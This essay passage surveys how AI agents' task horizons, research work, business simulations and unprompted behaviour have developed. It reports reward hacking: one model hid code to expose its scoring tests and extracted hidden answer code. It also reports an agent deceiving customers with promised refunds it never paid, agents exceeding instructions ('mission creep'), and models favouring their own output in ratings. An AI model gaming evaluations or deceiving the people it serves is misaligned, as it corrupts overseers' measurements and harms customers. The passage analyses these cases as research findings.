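where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

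The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing 1,000 one-hour math problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

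The people whose times METR used to measure task length were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who knows the project might need far less time, so a two-hour task in METR's suite may correspond to a shorter piece of everyday work.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 59 minutes. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, between late 2028 and early 2031.

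Progress has been faster than that. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At this rate, models would reach 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away, in the autumn of 2027.

METR needed the new tasks because models could complete nearly all of the old ones, so their estimated horizons depended on a handful of very long tasks. In May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. METR (2026) found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it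 lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. Because the tasks changed, the one-hour and 27-hour estimates are not exactly comparable, though no plausible correction would remove most of the increase.

Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to estimate. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated these runs.

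### What it means to succeed half the time

An employer would not normally assign a week's work to someone who fails half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out what a horizon implies for higher standards in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

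p = 0.5^(t / h).

Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives 0.322 × h as the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time. For an agent with a horizon of 27 hours, that length is about 8.7 hours.

| Success rate required | Length of task, for a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

How much an agent's failure rate matters depends on how hard its work is to check. If a program can verify a proof in seconds, a mathematician can run an agent ten times and throw away the failures. A company that lets an agent move money between accounts may need it to succeed more than 99% of the time.

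Ord's formula roughly fits the averages. It predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 59-minute horizon, would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, and METR measured 80% success at 15 minutes. The formula describes individual tasks less well. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. If failures were random, GPT-5 would have had about an even chance of completing each of these tasks, and only about 3% of them would have had the same result every time over six attempts.

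So the model failed mostly because some tasks required something it could not do, and only partly because small slips added up. A second attempt helps only with the slips.

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR calculates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all without faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

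### Tasks from inside AI companies

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, so there is little need for value judgments. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI could replace large numbers of office workers.

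AI companies have since published success rates on their own work, which can be used to check that conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are well below METR's, but their rapid increase is hard to reconcile with the view that progress on benchmarks reveals almost nothing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

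Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Agents' success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than they would if agents failed at a constant rate. At a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. If the tasks in OpenAI's two groups typically take three and six hours, 46% success on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones, but the actual figure is 35%. Short tasks fail more often than a constant rate would imply. At that rate, agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts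 in AI are Wrong*, estimates that they reach 80% only at 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, even after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes in similar data published by Google.

This pattern suggests that many failures have little to do with how long a task takes. For example, an agent that misreads a request will fail whether the work takes ten minutes or a day.

Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's tests give tasks 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI, and he considers such charts badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure a task. METR used generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If experts were always ten times as fast, a gap of about three times would remain. That is still large, and it probably reflects work that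 has no test suite and whose requirements are not fully written down.

### When the goal is vague

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand, and no model did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

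Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of Epoch's standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in this work. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to improve a draft by reviewing it.

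A researcher who finds five results has to decide which one a reader needs to know. A bad choice produces no error message, so an agent cannot correct it the way it corrects a bug. If the agent also overrates its own work, it has little reason to start again.

METR's update included tasks of this type. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

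Models are getting better at designing tests, though. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently pass as respectable work and still not be one an expert would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, because each result needs an expert's opinion and experts disagree.

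Anthropic measures how much of its own research Claude does from something closer to a vague goal. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure, which is a reason for caution because Epoch found that models favor their own work. Still, generous ratings can't easily explain such a large increase.

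Researchers at OpenAI said the remaining weakness is judgment. They complained about "AI slop" and about agents' sense of which experiments are worthwhile. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

### Running a business

Running a small business is a useful test of how well an AI system can pursue a vague goal. The aim of making money is simple, but the owner has to decide what to sell, whom to trust and when to say no.

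Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, simulates a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. None of these steps is hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the person who tried the same task. But every model also had runs that failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

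The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so lack of memory does not explain them. More likely, the agent made one wrong assumption, such as that a delivery had arrived, and interpreted everything afterward based on it.

On a second version that simulates a full year, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The instructions told agents to do whatever it took to maximize their balance, and Opus 4.6 took this literally, promising customers refunds and then not paying them. A human manager would understand that an owner who says "whatever it takes" doesn't mean fraud.

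Anthropic tried the same thing with real goods in Project Vend, which began in 2025 with a small shop in its office. Toner recounts some of the early results in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The agent invented an address for electronic payments, so customers' money could not reach it. After employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects at a loss, without looking up their cost. It also told someone it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and red tie.

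In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools for tracking costs made the shop mostly profitable. But the agent's commercial skills had improved faster than its ability to tell when a customer was testing it, and employees could still talk it into bad deals. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a future delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that a 1958 law prohibits trading in onion futures.

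### What agents do when nobody gives them a task

An owner who tells an agent to make a profit has given it a goal. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, studied what agents do without one. He wrote software that repeatedly prompted a model to think and act, and gave it a lasting memory but no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs with six models from four companies.

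Some agents started projects and worked on them over several rounds. Others ran small investigations into their own thinking or wrote philosophical reflections on what they were. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run, which suggests that training had left each with a habit. A person with a free week also follows habits, but usually has needs, plans and other people to consider. These agents had almost nothing to act on except themselves, so they were unlikely to come up with a useful goal.

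Anthropic saw a similar drift when it let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a task. In nearly every conversation, they began discussing the nature of consciousness, and in many they went on to thank each other and exchange spiritual remarks.

AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives agents more to work with. Several models each have a computer and internet access, they share a chat, and people can watch them. Their first goal, in the spring of 2025, was to choose a charity and raise money for it. They collected about $2,000 in a month. In December 2025, Sage set them the goal of performing random acts of kindness, which left nearly everything else open. One agent decided to send thank-you emails to well-known programmers. Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, received his on Christmas Day and responded furiously.

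The agent had found Pike, described his work and delivered the message, all without help. But it misjudged whether a stranger would want a machine's gratitude. It could not have learned this from its surroundings before it sent the email, so it needed a good sense of what people value.

These models are all several generations old, and newer ones make better choices in at least some settings. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 made a sensible plan for a newsletter business. But Mollick had told it to earn him money, so it was still deciding how to reach someone else's goal, as models do in the games of ARC-AGI-3.

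### Rewarding curiosity

Reinforcement learning usually needs somebody to define success. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed around 1990 that a system could instead reward itself for finding things it did not yet understand. Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a well-known version in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). The agent predicts what will happen after each action, and its reward is proportional to its error:

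reward = c × ‖predicted vector − actual vector‖².

The vectors describe the next scene, and c is a constant. As the agent learns to predict a place, the reward there shrinks, so the agent moves on. With no other reward, an agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* Dying sends the agent back to the start, which it can already predict, so staying alive brings more reward.

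A television showing random noise defeats this method. The agent can never predict the next image, so it can collect rewards forever by watching. One remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. If its error for a puzzle falls from 10 to 6, it earns 4. Its error for the noise stays at 10, so it earns nothing and stops watching.

Open-ended learning extends this idea from single situations to whole tasks. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by a Google DeepMind team led by Edward Hughes, defines a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if it keeps producing things that the observer could not have predicted but can learn from. Random noise does not qualify because it teaches the observer nothing, and neither does a finished textbook, because it soon stops being new.

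Voyager (2023) applied a simple form of this to a language model. GPT-4 played *Minecraft*, a game without a fixed objective. It repeatedly proposed a next task based on what it was carrying and what it could already do, wrote a program to do it, and saved the programs that worked. It collected 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier agents. This is a modest example of a model setting its own tasks, although the researchers had told it to discover as many different things as possible.

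Curiosity would help an agent explore a company's files and perhaps find the untested backups, but it wouldn't help the agent recognize that the backups matter more than some equally surprising fact about the office printers. For that, an agent needs to know what the people around it care about and what would happen if the backups failed. Language models have learned a lot about both from text. Developers could use that knowledge to rate possible goals, and some research on open-ended learning already uses a language model to judge which new tasks are interesting. The model's ratings then become the reward, with the same risks as any other AI grader.

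### Whether initiative is missing or held back

One reading of the evidence is that present models lack initiative. Models left alone fall into habits, and when given an open-ended goal, they often choose something easy to do and describe, regardless of whether it is worth doing. OpenAI's own account of its progress fits this reading. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that the company had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report discussed some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people.

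The other reading is that developers train and deploy models to wait. A model does nothing between requests, so it cannot notice neglected backups then. Post-training rewards it for doing what a user asked, and a model that abandoned the request for something it judged more important would score badly. Anthropic describes Claude finding a fault in a data pipeline, repairing it and testing the repair, then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. The model may well have been able to make that decision itself, but it stopped because somebody wanted it to.

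There is also some evidence that models produce better ideas when given the opportunity. The same OpenAI researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Someone had asked for better pretraining without specifying which idea to pursue, and choosing that idea is much of the skill in research.

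Both readings are probably partly right. Agents do nothing between requests because they were designed that way, and a timer that woke them every hour would change this. Restrictions don't explain the poor choices agents made during free time in AI Village and Szeider's experiment, because those agents had permission to do almost anything. Agents have also exceeded their instructions, which Mowshowitz calls "mission creep" and describes as common in GPT-6.2 Astra, but this shows persistence more than judgment.

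A better experiment would put a current model in a real organization for several months, with access to its records, a small budget and permission to start projects. Experienced employees would get the same terms. Judges who did not know who had started each project could rate the results a year later. The agent would need some way to keep what it learned, so the test would also partly measure continual learning. Companies have reason to hesitate, since an agent that chooses its own projects is harder to supervise than one that waits for instructions.
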